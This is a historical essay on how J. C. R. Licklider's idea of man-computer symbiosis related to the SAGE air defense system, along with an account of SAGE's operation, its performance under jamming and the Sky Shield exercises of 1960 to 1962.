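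Licklider's work on speech led him to the same conclusion for a simpler reason. He wanted to store speech as a series of on-or-off decisions and play it back, and he needed at least one second of it, preferably five or ten. Each electronic circuit could hold one decision and cost about $25. At an illustrative rate of 10,000 decisions a second, storing one second of speech would have cost $250,000. Licklider said that to avoid this expense, he sneaked into digital computers that others were building and programmed them. He thought this was how he first got to use one.

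He could not date this, and it is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Elsewhere in the same interview he said that he did not know digital computing when he decided to give up on analog models. *Joseph C. R. Licklider*, another biographical entry, includes former student Robert Rosin's recollection that Licklider's MIT laboratory had no computer equipment in the fall of 1956 and that Licklider did not appear to know about computers. Rosin may not have known about all of Licklider's work, but any earlier programming had evidently not become a regular part of Licklider's research.

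### Wesley Clark and the TX computers

Clark belonged to Lincoln's Advanced Development Group, which advised the SAGE project but worked, in his words, "kind of off to the side" of it. The group's machines included two experimental transistor computers, the small TX-0 and the much more ambitious TX-2. Both had a display screen and a light pen, similar to the screen and light gun on SAGE's consoles, but people used them very differently. A SAGE operator had a fixed set of commands, but a researcher signed up for the TX-2 in blocks of hours, had the whole machine to himself, and could change the program while working on the problem.

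In 1988 Clark and Licklider both described how Licklider came to use the TX-2. Clark said he had wandered down the hall from the machine, in the basement of Lincoln's Building A, and found Licklider behind some equipment, doing experiments on perception. He introduced himself and invited Licklider to learn to program the TX-2. Licklider remembered Clark giving him a lecture and suggesting that he spend a couple of hours a day at the computer. In 2000 Clark said he had only demonstrated the machine and left Licklider to draw his own conclusions.

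The dates conflict. Clark thought he and Licklider had known each other since about 1954 or 1955, but he dated the TX-0 to 1955 or 1956 and the TX-2 to later still. He also told Pelkey that both men had attended evening discussions on information theory and learning machines around the time Lincoln was being set up. If so, he would hardly have needed to introduce himself years later. Most likely, they met at the discussions, and the demonstration came around 1956 or 1957, possibly on the TX-0.

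It is also unclear how much Licklider used the Lincoln computers. He said that one could get one's hands on them "a little bit" and that he "did not get hours" on them. He came away convinced that he had to have one.

SAGE's engineering helped produce the interactive computers that impressed Licklider, even if he had little to do with designing SAGE itself. Clark traced the hands-on style of the TX machines to Whirlwind and to the Memory Test Computer, which the laboratory built to test the magnetic-core memory that SAGE later used.

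The TX computers may have attracted Licklider partly because they responded immediately, as his analog equipment had. They were also more flexible. After leaving MIT, he programmed one of his models on the LGP-30, a small digital computer that was also more flexible than his analog machines but much slower. His analog computer had solved the problem 30 times a second and displayed the answer while he turned the knobs. The LGP-30 took two and a half days, about 6.5 million times as long.

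### The move to Bolt Beranek and Newman

By 1957 Licklider's plans for a psychology department were failing. He had brought McGill and Jenkins from Lincoln to the MIT campus and taken on five doctoral students, but he had not thought to tell the faculty that he was starting a department. The dean found out only after the group had begun to award degrees. Outside psychologists judged the group a good nucleus for a department, and MIT seemed ready to make it official, but by then Licklider had decided that he could not build a department and learn digital computing at the same time. Then Miller accepted a professorship at Harvard, and the group began to break up.

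Licklider left that year for Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consulting firm founded by MIT professors he knew. As he remembered the agreement, he would set up a psychoacoustics laboratory, and the firm would buy a digital computer for him to master.

Other accounts place his change of direction after his move to BBN. Rheingold, drawing on the earlier interview, describes a "religious conversion" to interactive computing there on the PDP-1, a computer that arrived in 1959. In *More on Licklider*, Raymond Nickerson, a later BBN psychologist, passed on a story that Licklider switched from analog to digital computers at BBN while modeling how noise suppresses dental pain. The PDP-1 was the first interactive computer Licklider could use for long stretches, so it may well have had the greater effect on him. But it cannot have given him the idea, because he had already proposed in a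 manuscript dated August 20, 1957 that several people share a large digital computer through screens and other devices.

When asked in 1988 about the origins of his 1960 paper on symbiosis, Licklider cited records he had kept of his own working time and an experience with Jerome Elkind, but did not mention SAGE. Elkind, a graduate student studying how people follow a moving target by hand, had too many graphs to see at once. They marked the data points with heavy blobs, laid about a hundred sheets on the floor of an MIT building, and looked down from a mezzanine. The relationship they had been searching for was then obvious, and almost all the work had gone into reaching the point where they could see it.

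## Licklider's use of SAGE in his writings, 1957 to 1960

Licklider wrote about SAGE several times while he was forming the idea of symbiosis, although he left SAGE out of his 1988 account of the idea's origins. He put its name in the title of a 1957 manuscript and criticized it in a 1958 report to the Air Force. In his well-known 1960 paper, he cited it once with approval but also rejected systems that closely fit its description.

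### The 1957 manuscript

"The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking" is a typescript with handwritten corrections, dated August 20, 1957. Licklider wrote it for a special study by the National Academy of Sciences and the Air Force's research command. The title puns on "sage", a wise person, and hints that the existing SAGE was not wise enough. Licklider wanted to improve scientific and technical thinking, which had little to do with air defense.

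Licklider proposed a network of "information centers", or thinking centers. Each would have a large digital computer with a very extensive memory, and telecommunication channels would link centers for related fields. SAGE's network of direction centers had much the same layout. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* concludes that he was following SAGE as a model, and the title of his proposal makes that hard to dispute, at least for the layout.

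Scientists would speak to the computer through microphones, write with a stylus on a large flat surface that also served as a display, draw curves for comparison with the computer's own, or type. The computer would respond through plotted curves, large screens, printed pages and loudspeakers. *Extending Interactivity* adds a light gun. SAGE's consoles had screens and light guns, but an operator could only point and set switches. No computer of the 1950s could recognize ordinary speech.

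SAGE's operators all used one computer at once, but all for the same air defense program. Licklider wanted "simultaneous (rapid time-sharing) use" of the computer by many people, each with a different problem. This is one of the earliest written uses of "time-sharing" in that sense. SAGE's engineers used the word for the fixed cycle in which their program's routines took turns, and Licklider may have taken it from them.

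Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had probably first heard of time-sharing from a young Briton at a meeting in Paris, around 1960. He was mistaken, because his own manuscript mentioning it is about three years older. He did not mention SAGE when he explained symbiosis in the same interview, but given this error, the omission is weak evidence that SAGE had not influenced him.

IBM also borrowed from SAGE when it built Sabre, American Airlines' reservation system. It kept both the network and the fixed procedure, so clerks entered bookings and the program handled them all in the same way. Licklider kept the network and the screens but wanted users to decide what the computer should do.

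Licklider expected four kinds of people to work in the "truly SAGE" system: scientists, engineers and other "thinkers"; "impedance matchers", who would help the thinkers operate the equipment; programmers; and maintenance staff. Impedance matchers were named after the electronic parts that let two unlike circuits work together. The system would still have had a support crew, whose job was to serve the thinkers.

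Licklider recommended studying creative thinking, improving data-processing techniques, researching artificial intelligence, and building a small experimental system. He saw "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to the tasks that at first seemed to suit each one. He thought a machine that worked partly as people do would be easier to couple to a person. The Fitts list helped designers separate human work from machine work, but Licklider expected the boundary to move and partly disappear.

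### The 1958 report to the Air Force

The phrase "man-computer symbiosis" apparently first appears in a report that Licklider presented on November 20 and 21, 1958, for the Committee on the Roles of Men in Future Air Force Systems. He wrote that "we" had been using the phrase, so it was already in use among the committee's members, probably since that summer.

Licklider began with a joke in which the President presses a golden button, lights flash, and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. He then told the Air Force not to expect such a machine soon in intelligence analysis, mission planning or battle control. He thought machines would need another 10 to 20 years before they could do much militarily significant thinking alone, and he wanted research in the meantime on how people and computers could communicate.

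SAGE was the obvious example because people had more experience with it than with any other large system in which people and computers analyzed a situation and controlled the response. Licklider thought it gave a poor idea of what he had in mind. He wrote that its designers had originally conceived of it as very largely automatic and had added its many operators mainly for tasks that turned out to be impracticable for the computer. He considered the result "too much a matter of men aiding the machine".

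That history is right about SAGE's mappers, track monitors and height operators. But in March 1953, when SAGE was still a prototype in Cambridge, Wieser told his audience that the process was not wholly automatic and that people decided which aircraft were targets. In 1957 Everett and his colleagues defended leaving tactical judgments to officers, arguing that officers made them better. Neither account describes a plan for the computer to commit fighters by itself. Licklider had taken part in Project Charles in 1951 and may have remembered more ambitious talk from that time. Still, by 1953 at the latest, the engineers had chosen to leave some jobs to people.

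The setting may have made Licklider's criticism of SAGE sharper. A committee on the roles of men had good reason to look for better roles than restarting lost tracks, and Licklider wanted the Air Force to pay for research into them. The Air Force later paid for most of the work behind his 1960 paper. But it also owned SAGE and had spent heavily on it, so his criticism was unlikely to please his sponsor.

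### From the fig tree to the computer

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) turned the Air Force report into a general argument. The paper opened the first issue of a new engineering journal on human factors. It begins with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva lives and feeds inside the fig. Neither species can reproduce without the other. Biologists call such a partnership between unlike organisms symbiosis, and Licklider hoped that people and computers would form one.

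Licklider's definition of symbiosis must require more than mutual dependence, because SAGE would otherwise meet it. The crew could not track a mass raid without the computer, which could not manage the raid without the crew. Licklider excluded such systems by asking who was helping whom.

Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements. The first was "mechanically extended man", a term J. D. North of the British aircraft maker Boulton Paul had used in 1954. In this arrangement, a person supplies the initiative and judges the result, while the machine extends the person's arm or eye. The second was found in some large computer-centered control systems, where automation had since reversed these roles and the remaining people were "there more to help than to be helped". Licklider suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines". They had started out to be fully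 automatic but had fallen short, so their operators mainly did what designers had found infeasible to automate.

Licklider almost certainly meant SAGE in this passage, although he did not name it. He called the systems "semi-automatic", in quotation marks, and he had made the same complaint about SAGE by name sixteen months earlier. He also wrote that such systems "are not symbiotic", which contradicts the explanation in *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* that he coined the term for semi-automatic systems with people in them.

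One of the two aims of symbiosis was to have computers help people while they were still deciding what the problem was. The computers of 1960 could work only on problems that someone had already formulated, with every alternative foreseen. Licklider thought many problems would be easier to solve by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning.

Licklider's other aim was speed. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets 47 seconds of computing and twenty feet of printed numbers, after the battle is over. SAGE had already solved this problem for air defense. Its computer kept up with the aircraft by working through alternatives that programmers had foreseen years before. SAGE therefore achieved the speed Licklider wanted but did very little toward his aim of helping people formulate new problems.

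### The division of roles

Licklider based his division of work on a comparison of people and computers that resembles the 1951 Fitts list. Fitts and his fellow psychologists had credited machines with doing many things at once, but Licklider described the computer as very fast and limited to one or a few elementary operations at a time. He described the human nervous system as slow and noisy but with many channels active in parallel. Fitts's group had been thinking of machines in general, while Licklider was thinking of a digital computer with a single processor.

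In Licklider's scheme, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also supply vague but useful memories, for example that someone had done relevant work around 1947. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model and test it against data, run simulations, plot graphs and retrieve information. Where there was enough basis for statistical analysis, it would make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action. It would also recognize patterns as far as was useful, but people would remain clearly better at that.

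People would also handle events so improbable that nobody had written a routine for them. Licklider noted that the probabilities of many such events can add up to something much too large to neglect. Suppose there are 200 kinds of unforeseen event, each independent of the others and each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on a given day. The chance that at least one happens that day is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

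Licklider criticized semi-automatic systems for using people where automation had failed, yet he wanted people in a symbiotic system to "fill in the gaps" when the computer had no suitable routine. This makes the contrast with SAGE less clear, so his objection has to be about how much of people's work consisted of such tasks. He wrote that operators of the semi-automatic systems were responsible *mainly* for leftover tasks, whereas people in a symbiotic system would fill gaps in addition to directing the work.

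### Eighty-five percent of one man's time

Licklider drew his evidence that people needed such a partner from his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, because he could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking. Keeping records soon became his main activity, and he gave up the detailed plan.

Licklider reported that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time "getting into a position to think", to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. In one case he compared six experiments on how well listeners understood speech through noise. Because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, he spent several hours converting the results to a common form, then read off the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he often chose problems according to how much clerical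 work they required.

Licklider's record of his own working time is very weak as a measurement. He was the only subject, and he decided which activities counted as preparation. He published no table of hours or categories, and nobody else checked his classification. He was also hardly neutral, since he already wanted an interactive computer of his own and finished his proposal for a thinking machine the same summer.

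Licklider acknowledged in the paper that his sampling was inadequate, and wrote of his pattern of work, "I hope it is not" typical, "but I fear it is". Both *Extending Interactivity* and *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* apply the 85 percent figure directly to clerical and mechanical work, but Licklider gave it for getting into a position to think, and wrote separately that his time went "mainly" to clerical activities. The difference matters because some preparation is itself thinking. A person plotting points by hand may notice that one of them looks wrong, and somebody had to think of laying Elkind's graphs out on a floor.

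The exact figure affects how much a computer could help. If a fraction f of the work is preparation and a computer does that part k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With f = 0.85 and k = 10, the factor is about 4.3. With f = 0.5, it is only 1.8. Even an infinitely fast computer could not raise these factors above 6.7 and 2, respectively. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had expected interactive computing to double or triple productivity, or multiply it by "four or ten". Saving time on preparation could produce a tenfold gain only if preparation made up at least 90 percent of the work, so a gain that large depended on people also thinking better, or differently, with a computer.

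A much lower percentage would still have justified building the machine, and most researchers of the 1950s would have agreed that they spent hours on calculations and graphs. But Licklider did rely on the study. In an interview that *Joseph C. R. Licklider* quotes, he recalled that "a lot hinged on a little study" of how he spent his time. Because the study covered a scientist at a desk and contains no information about how weapons directors spent their time, it could support his plans for research much better than his plans for military command.

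### What was missing

Licklider did not think anyone could build a symbiotic system in 1960. He listed five obstacles, some of which SAGE had overcome for its narrow purpose.

| Obstacle | What Licklider wanted | What SAGE had |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in speed and cost | Many people sharing one computer, each with a separate problem | Many people sharing one computer and one program |
| Memory size | Room for billions of bits | Drums holding about 5 million bits |
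| Memory organization | Retrieval by name and by pattern | Retrieval of tracks and flight plans in set forms |
| Language | Instructions that state goals | A fixed set of commands |
| Displays and controls | Drawing, handwriting, shared wall displays and speech | Screens, switches and light guns |

Sharing would spread the cost of a computer that was too fast and too expensive for one person. Licklider thought that in 10 or 15 years a "thinking center" might combine such a computer with the functions of a library, and that a network of these centers might serve users over leased lines. This proposal repeated the 1957 plan but did not name SAGE.

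Licklider favored a scheme for organizing memory called trie memory, devised by Edward Fredkin, a colleague at BBN. It stores a word one letter at a time, and the cell for each letter holds the address where the search for the next letter begins. "Manual" and "manuscript" share the cells for their first four letters. A person who remembered only the start of an author's name could follow those letters and see which names began with them.

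In discussing language, Licklider observed that people give computers step-by-step instructions but give each other goals. SAGE had begun to close this gap in one respect, since a weapons director chose a tactic and the computer worked out the headings. Licklider suggested that users might call up ready-made routines by name and combine them as needed. SAGE had the routines, but its operators could combine them only in the orders that the programmers had provided for.

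Licklider was more critical of how such systems seated their crews. He wrote that laboratory experiments had repeatedly shown advantages for teams that coordinated informally around one large display over teams at individual consoles linked by computer. SAGE used the second arrangement. He did not name the experiments. RAND's experiments with manual crews could not have settled the question, because RAND did not compare those crews with crews at computer consoles.

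Licklider took speech seriously as a way to communicate with computers because a military commander could not leave the job to learn typing and might have no more than ten minutes for a critical decision. He estimated that real conversation with a computer would need about 2,000 words. Specialists could not yet build a recognizer for that many, but he knew of several organizations that would happily try to do so in five years.

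### SAGE's jobs and the symbiosis picture

Licklider described semi-automatic systems in general terms and did not examine each position in SAGE's crew. Applying his test to each position, by asking whether the computer helps the operator or the operator helps the computer, gives a more mixed result than his description suggests.

| SAGE post | The person's part | The computer's part | Fit with symbiosis |
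|---|---|---|---|
| Radar mapper | Hid clutter from the equipment | Tracked what remained | Poor |
| Track monitor | Rescued tracks the program had trouble following | Tracked everything else | Poor |
| Height operator | Made the final adjustment to the antenna | Requested the height and pointed the antenna roughly | Poor |
| Manual data technician | Entered flight plans on punched cards | Compared the plans with tracks | Very poor |
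| Identification officer | Judged doubtful matches for up to a minute | Found the details of the track and the plan | Partial |
| Intercept director | Followed the interception and sometimes read headings aloud | Calculated the headings | Partial |
| Weapons director | Chose the squadron and the tactics, and what to hold back | Showed where and when each squadron could intercept | Good |

The track monitor is the clearest case of a person helping a machine. The monitor worked on whatever aircraft the program lost or passed on as difficult, and succeeded by getting the program working again. This used a human strength, since Licklider expected people to remain better than computers at recognizing patterns. But the monitor did not choose the question or decide what to do with the answer. The data technician's work was even further from symbiosis, because it was the clerical labor that Licklider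 wanted computers to take over.

The weapons director weighed the computer's options against considerations that were not on the screen, an arrangement close to the partnership Licklider described. Licklider seems to have recognized this. He imagined a computer proposing a course of action that agreed with a person's own judgment, and he defended the example as "not a far-fetched" one because SAGE's computers already suggested courses of action. He did not name SAGE anywhere else in the paper's main argument.

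Even the weapons director lacked much of what Licklider wanted. A director could not have the computer simulate another twenty bombers arriving from the north in ten minutes unless a programmer had provided for that question. The Air Force had also set the goal in advance. The director chose means and priorities within an air battle, whereas Licklider's scientist could quickly abandon a hypothesis and set the machine to work on another.

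Whether leftover tasks made up the main part of the crew's work depends on how one counts. Three weapons directors with five intercept directors each, and a technician for every intercept director, would come to 33 people, about a third of a crew of a little over a hundred. But the technicians pressed buttons on request, and intercept directors who read headings over the radio were doing the job of a data link. Licklider's "mainly" is probably a fair description of the hours worked in a direction center, though a less fair one of the decisions the center existed to make.

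Wieser's account of the prototype is much closer to symbiosis than Licklider's account of the finished system. His statement that people "make decisions and improvise while the computer handles the routine tasks" resembles Licklider's wording, in which machines do "the routinizable work". Licklider was a consultant at Lincoln when Wieser gave his talk and could have heard the system described this way. There is no evidence that he heard or read the talk itself, and the idea was common enough by then for both men to have reached it separately. An important difference is that Licklider's users would decide the purpose of the work, which was already settled in the process that Wieser's operators supervised.

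### Ten years or five hundred

Licklider allowed that this division might not last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered their own, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future" to them partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. He qualified even his statement that people would set the goals with the phrase "at least in the early years".

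An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Writing in 1960, Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500". That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it shows that his case for symbiosis did not depend on machines having a permanent limit. Even a short interval would be worth having, and he expected those years to be the most creative in history.

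Licklider differed from some of his friends in this view. He told Aspray and Norberg that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence research, tended to see interaction with a computer as a convenient way to write their programs. Licklider thought there would be a "considerable interval" before machines took over, and that working with the computer would be essential during that time.

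Licklider's complaint about SAGE also takes on a different meaning if symbiosis was only an interim before machines did most thinking. People in a symbiotic system, like SAGE's operators, were then doing work that nobody could yet automate, though at a higher level. A better tracking program would eliminate a track monitor's job, and a sufficiently good thinking program might eliminate a scientist's. The difference in 1960 was that the scientist directed the work while the symbiosis lasted.

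### Model, counter-example or both

Popular histories usually treat SAGE as an inspiration for Licklider. Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* credits it with greatly influencing many who worked on it, including him. *Extending Interactivity* claims more specifically that he combined SAGE's many simultaneous users with the freedom that the TX-0 and TX-2 gave to one user at a time. The 1957 manuscript supports this well. Its title names SAGE, and the network it describes, of large computers with many people at screens, is recognizably SAGE's. The TX computers had no such network, and Licklider's studies of hearing gave him no reason to imagine one.

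The case for SAGE as a counter-example rests on Licklider's most explicit statements. In 1958 he named the system and explained why it was not symbiotic, and in 1960 he turned that explanation into a general category. Licklider, who introduced the term "man-computer symbiosis", also wrote in the 1960 paper that no such symbioses existed yet, which contradicts descriptions of SAGE as the first one.

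These two readings are compatible because Licklider could accept some parts of SAGE and reject others. He took its equipment and layout as proof that people could work with a large computer through screens, at a distance and without waiting, but he objected to the position of most of its operators. He need not have changed his mind between August 1957 and November 1958, because he already thought the original had missed something when he called his own proposal the "truly" SAGE system.

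The view that SAGE was both a model and a counter-example for Licklider therefore fits all three texts best, but it doesn't settle how much SAGE contributed to the idea of symbiosis itself. Licklider drew his argument that people waste their thinking time on clerical work from his own work, and he could have made it if SAGE had never existed. The network of thinking centers is much harder to imagine without SAGE. That network takes up one paragraph of the 1960 paper, under the first of the five obstacles.

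## SAGE in service, 1958 to the 1980s

For about 25 years, SAGE crews monitored ordinary air traffic, practiced interceptions and defended the continent against mock attacks by American bombers. They never faced an attack by enemy bombers. The evidence on how well Lincoln Laboratory's division of work between operators and computers performed comes from those exercises, official histories and people who worked on the system.

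### Opening and closing the centers

The New York sector, run from McGuire Air Force Base, went into operation first. McMullen's official Air Defense Command history, *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*, dates this to June 1958, a month earlier than some accounts. In the talk by Earnest and colleagues, Wong recalled that 70 programmers went to McGuire to install the program, 40 to the second center and only 15 to each later one. Centers then opened about every two months until Sioux City completed the network in December 1961. The Computer History Museum puts full operation in 1963, probably because it counts the Canadian center at North Bay, Ontario, as the last.

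Sources also disagree on how many centers there were. MITRE counts 24 direction centers and the museum 23 sites, while Wong remembered 20 direction centers, four combat centers and a combined center at North Bay. Some of the difference comes from mixing the two kinds of center. There were probably 22 sectors. In December 1961 the Canadian air staff proposed one backup station per sector, 22 in all. McMullen reports that the Secretary of Defense later ordered six direction centers to close by mid-1964, then planned to close four more and keep twelve, which also adds up to 22.

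The main threat had begun to shift from bombers to missiles before the first center opened. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on October 4, 1957, which made intercontinental missiles look feasible and likely. SAGE could not detect such a missile or direct a weapon against it. Its direction centers were also conspicuous concrete blockhouses, so a few missiles could destroy much of the defense against bombers.

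In 1958 IBM offered a transistor computer that was smaller than SAGE's AN/FSQ-7 and, by IBM's account, seven times as fast. Air Defense Command planned to install it in ten underground "Super Combat Centers", each able to take over from the direction centers under its command. The command estimated that the American part would cost $2.47 billion through fiscal 1964, about 12 percent more than the cost of the network already under construction. The Air Force canceled the plan in March 1960, citing limited money and more urgent needs.

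After that SAGE shrank. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara proposed in November 1962 to close ten direction centers and 22 radars, saving $100 million a year, and a few weeks later cut the proposal to six centers and 17 radars. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command formed in 1957, estimated in a history of countermeasures that the Soviet Union could still send about 200 bombers over North America in a first attack. Air Defense Command's *Radar Programs for Air Defense 1946-1966* describes the radar network as somewhat reduced but still in regular operation in 1966. The last SAGE computers ran until 1982, according to the museum, or 1983, according to Edwards.

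### At the consoles

Odle remembered the weapons room at Duluth as a relaxed and enjoyable place to work. The day shift usually had four or five training flights for four or five controllers, so a controller typically directed one a day. Between flights the crew talked, read, watched television or studied for a monthly 100-question test, on which they had to score at least 90 percent.

The pilot connected the fighter's autopilot to the data link, and the aircraft then followed whatever Odle and his technician entered at the console, so the pilot could concentrate on finding the target by radar. Each controller still had to direct a certain number of interceptions every month by voice alone. Odle does not explain the rule, but a broken data link would have left voice as the only way to reach the pilot, and controllers who never practiced would have lost the skill. Odle needed that skill when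 he moved to Alaska, where air defense was still manual.

According to the Computer History Museum, filler knobs covered the unused button positions on SAGE consoles, and people wrote in pencil on the backs of some of them. One remark reads "Don't you feel useless" and another "I can't stand it". The museum also reports that operators described the work as endless hours of boredom broken by seconds of sheer terror.

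The pencilled remarks show that somebody near a console had time to spare and was not always happy, but not how common the feeling was. The museum gives no writer or date for them. The writer may have been a maintenance technician, since someone had to take a knob out of the panel to write on its back. "Don't you feel useless" could be a joke addressed to the knob, which filled a place where a working button might have been. "I can't stand it" is harder to explain away, but the writer might have meant the boredom, the night shift or the sergeant.

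Odle's memoir probably errs in the other direction. He wrote it long afterward about a job he had loved, and he worked in the weapons branch, which had the most decisions to make. He says little about the mappers and track monitors, whose work came closest to the passive watching that Fitts and his colleagues had warned against. The daily training flights gave controllers active work, as Fitts's group had recommended, but they gave less of it to monitors, who waited for the program to lose track of an aircraft.

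Neither source contains a measurement of skill, such as a comparison of tracking errors at the start and end of a shift, or of voice interceptions by controllers with a lot of practice and controllers with little. Odle's test scores come closest, but the tests covered regulations, aircraft performance and procedures, and a controller could know all of these and still be slow at the console.

### Jamming

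A bomber can hide from radar by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency, or by dropping chaff, metal-coated strips that produce echoes of their own. The geometry favors noise. A radar pulse has to travel out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's noise makes the trip only once and weakens with the square. At distance R, therefore:

noise ÷ echo is proportional to R² × (jammer power ÷ radar power)

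As the bomber comes closer, its echo eventually becomes strong enough to show through the noise. Engineers call this burn-through. The burn-through distance varies with the square root of the ratio of radar power to jammer power. If a radar can detect a jamming bomber at 40 miles, a jammer four times as strong cuts that to 20.

Early jammers covered only a narrow band of frequencies, so radar operators could escape by changing frequency. One type of radar had five frequencies that its operator could select with a switch, and the jamming crew had to keep hunting for the right one. According to NORAD, this gave operators on the ground a slim advantage in 1955. The carcinotron, an electronically tuned tube, soon ended that advantage by making it practical to jam a wide band all at once. Changing frequency within that band does not help against this technique, which is called barrage jamming.

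Jamming affected the manual system first. In October 1956 and January 1957, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, flew through the defended areas with new jammers and chaff. According to NORAD, the bombers completely jammed radars and almost eliminated closely controlled interceptions. Modified radars did much better in tests in 1958, but live training stopped from that February until October after a bomber and a fighter collided. The first SAGE crews therefore went on duty when almost nobody in air defense was practicing against live jamming. In March 1959 NORAD's commander, General Earle Partridge, warned that with the existing training the air defense system could achieve no more than half its effectiveness in an emergency.

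Deep River, held in 1961 and 1962, was the most informative official test of SAGE under jamming. SAC flew 12 missions, each with 30 to 40 aircraft, against SAGE and the Army missile batteries connected to it. NORAD summarized how well SAGE detected and tracked a moderate-sized force at high altitude.

| Conditions | SAGE surveillance |
|---|---|
| No jamming | Practically 100 percent effective |
| Moderate narrow-band jamming with chaff | Slightly impaired, mainly by the chaff |
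| Barrage jamming | Seriously impaired |
| Either kind of jamming with sophisticated maneuvers | Further degraded |

NORAD's summary gives no scores for the jammed missions, and tracking a bomber is only the first step toward shooting it down. But the pattern is believable, because the tracking program depended on finding a return near each predicted position. Chaff produces false returns, which can start false tracks or draw real ones off course. Heavy noise can obscure the true returns, leaving the program nothing to match. A mapper could mask the affected part of the screen, but that would also hide any bombers there.

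The countermeasures gave people new work. NORAD wanted anti-jamming consoles at its search radars, where an officer could see the unprocessed radar picture and control all the protective circuits. The SAGE project office recommended that the direction centers have an operator-controlled display for following strobes, the bright lines that jammers make on a radar screen. A strobe shows a jammer's direction but not its distance, so locating the jammer requires strobes from at least two radars. With ten jamming bombers, the strobes from two radars can cross at up to a hundred points, only ten of which mark aircraft. By Odle's time, electronic warfare had its own room at Duluth, alongside height finding, identification and weapons.

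Some of the new work went to equipment instead. One circuit compared the outputs of several receivers and automatically forwarded the best one. But money limited what the Air Force could install, and the Defense Department decided against further upgrades to SAGE. That decision ended a $23 million plan for directional antennas to protect the data link. NORAD said that without them it could not be sure of controlling its weapons under heavy jamming.

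### Sky Shield

The three Sky Shield exercises, in September 1960, October 1961 and September 1962, tested the whole continental system. The authorities grounded civilian aircraft so that bombers playing the enemy could jam freely. In the first exercise, about 360 interceptors flew 1,129 sorties against 310 bombers, according to Roger Mola's 2002 Smithsonian magazine article *This Is Only a Test*. During the second, controllers at McGuire marked friendly aircraft F and mock enemies K, for "faker", while the computer tracked up to 400 aircraft at once.

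The usual figures for how badly the defense did appear in the same article:

- Nearly half the low-altitude flights escaped detection.
- Of the flights that radar did detect, 40 percent then escaped tracking by changing their formation or altitude.
- SAGE tracked less than a third of the total distance flown within radar coverage.
- Against real Soviet bombers, the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter.

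Chaff did the most harm to SAGE. It degraded automatic tracking so much that crews had to track by hand, and they could not see the attackers clearly until well after the bombers had reached their bomb release point.

Mola drew on a NORAD report that the government partly declassified in 1997, and his article does not make clear whether the interception figure covers one exercise or all three. NORAD's history of countermeasures has only one paragraph on Sky Shield and gives no scores, so it neither confirms nor contradicts him. The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, a page by an Air National Guard unit, restates the upper limit of "no more than a quarter" as a result, saying that the defenders stopped about 25 percent of the bombers in the second exercise. The original figure is secondhand and supports, at most, the conclusion that a large majority of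 the bombers got through.

The figures are at least consistent with one another. If half the low-flying bombers escaped detection and 40 percent of the rest escaped tracking, the crews could follow about 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of them. To intercept 25 percent, they would have had to stop five of every six bombers they tracked. This rough calculation treats the whole force as flying low, but it suggests that most of the failure occurred in detection and tracking, before weapons directors had any decisions to make.

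In a large raid, operators tracking by hand could not have made up for the automatic tracking lost to jamming. If an operator needs five seconds to find an aircraft and correct its track on every 15-second sweep, one operator can maintain three tracks and twenty can maintain 60. The computer at McGuire could follow more than six times as many. Jamming therefore left operators with the volume of work that SAGE's designers had brought in the computer to handle.

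General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD during the second Sky Shield exercise, said that flight safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear damage had distorted many of the results. Leaving out the damage must have helped the defenders. NORAD also complained that in its regular training with SAC, the bombers' jammers were built for use against Soviet radars and largely did not match NORAD's. Soviet jammers designed for the American network could have done more harm.

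*Operation Sky Shield* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Military History*, judges the defense more favorably. It argues that the exercises exposed the weakness of SAC's high-altitude formations, a tactic from World War II. SAC then switched to single bombers flying low, modified its aircraft and canceled planned high-altitude designs, which suggests that the defenders had posed some danger to the old formations.

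Odle's crew scored much better in a later exercise at Duluth, where they were told afterward that they had stopped 99 percent of the attackers. Odle was directing the defense of the middle third of the region when a thunderstorm closed in on his fighters' base, and he had to deal with the weather, the refueling and the battle at the same time. He wrote that he had no idea how well he himself had done. He doesn't give the number of bombers or the rules for counting a kill, so his 99 percent is hard to compare with the one-quarter figure from Sky Shield.

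### Program changes and the backup system

Once SAGE was running, the division of work changed mainly through new versions of the program. Wong said that programmers at a center could make an emergency repair but could not alter the master tape, which came from the home office. They sent their changes there for the next version, and Earnest recalled that versions were typically many months apart.

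The first guidance program did not account for a fighter's turning radius and issued heading changes as if the fighter could make them instantly. At 500 knots in a 45-degree bank, a fighter turns in a circle with a radius of about 3.6 nautical miles and takes some 40 seconds to turn through 90 degrees. The program corrected the heading as errors appeared, which eventually brought the fighter roughly onto course. A later revision allowed for the turn in advance. This mattered most in an attack from the side, where the fighter had to begin its final turn at the right place.

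Operators could change some automatic features without waiting for a new version of the program. A crew that no longer trusted the automatic tracking could presumably take over more of it with the switches described in the SAGE Programming Agency's manual, within the limits the programmers had set.

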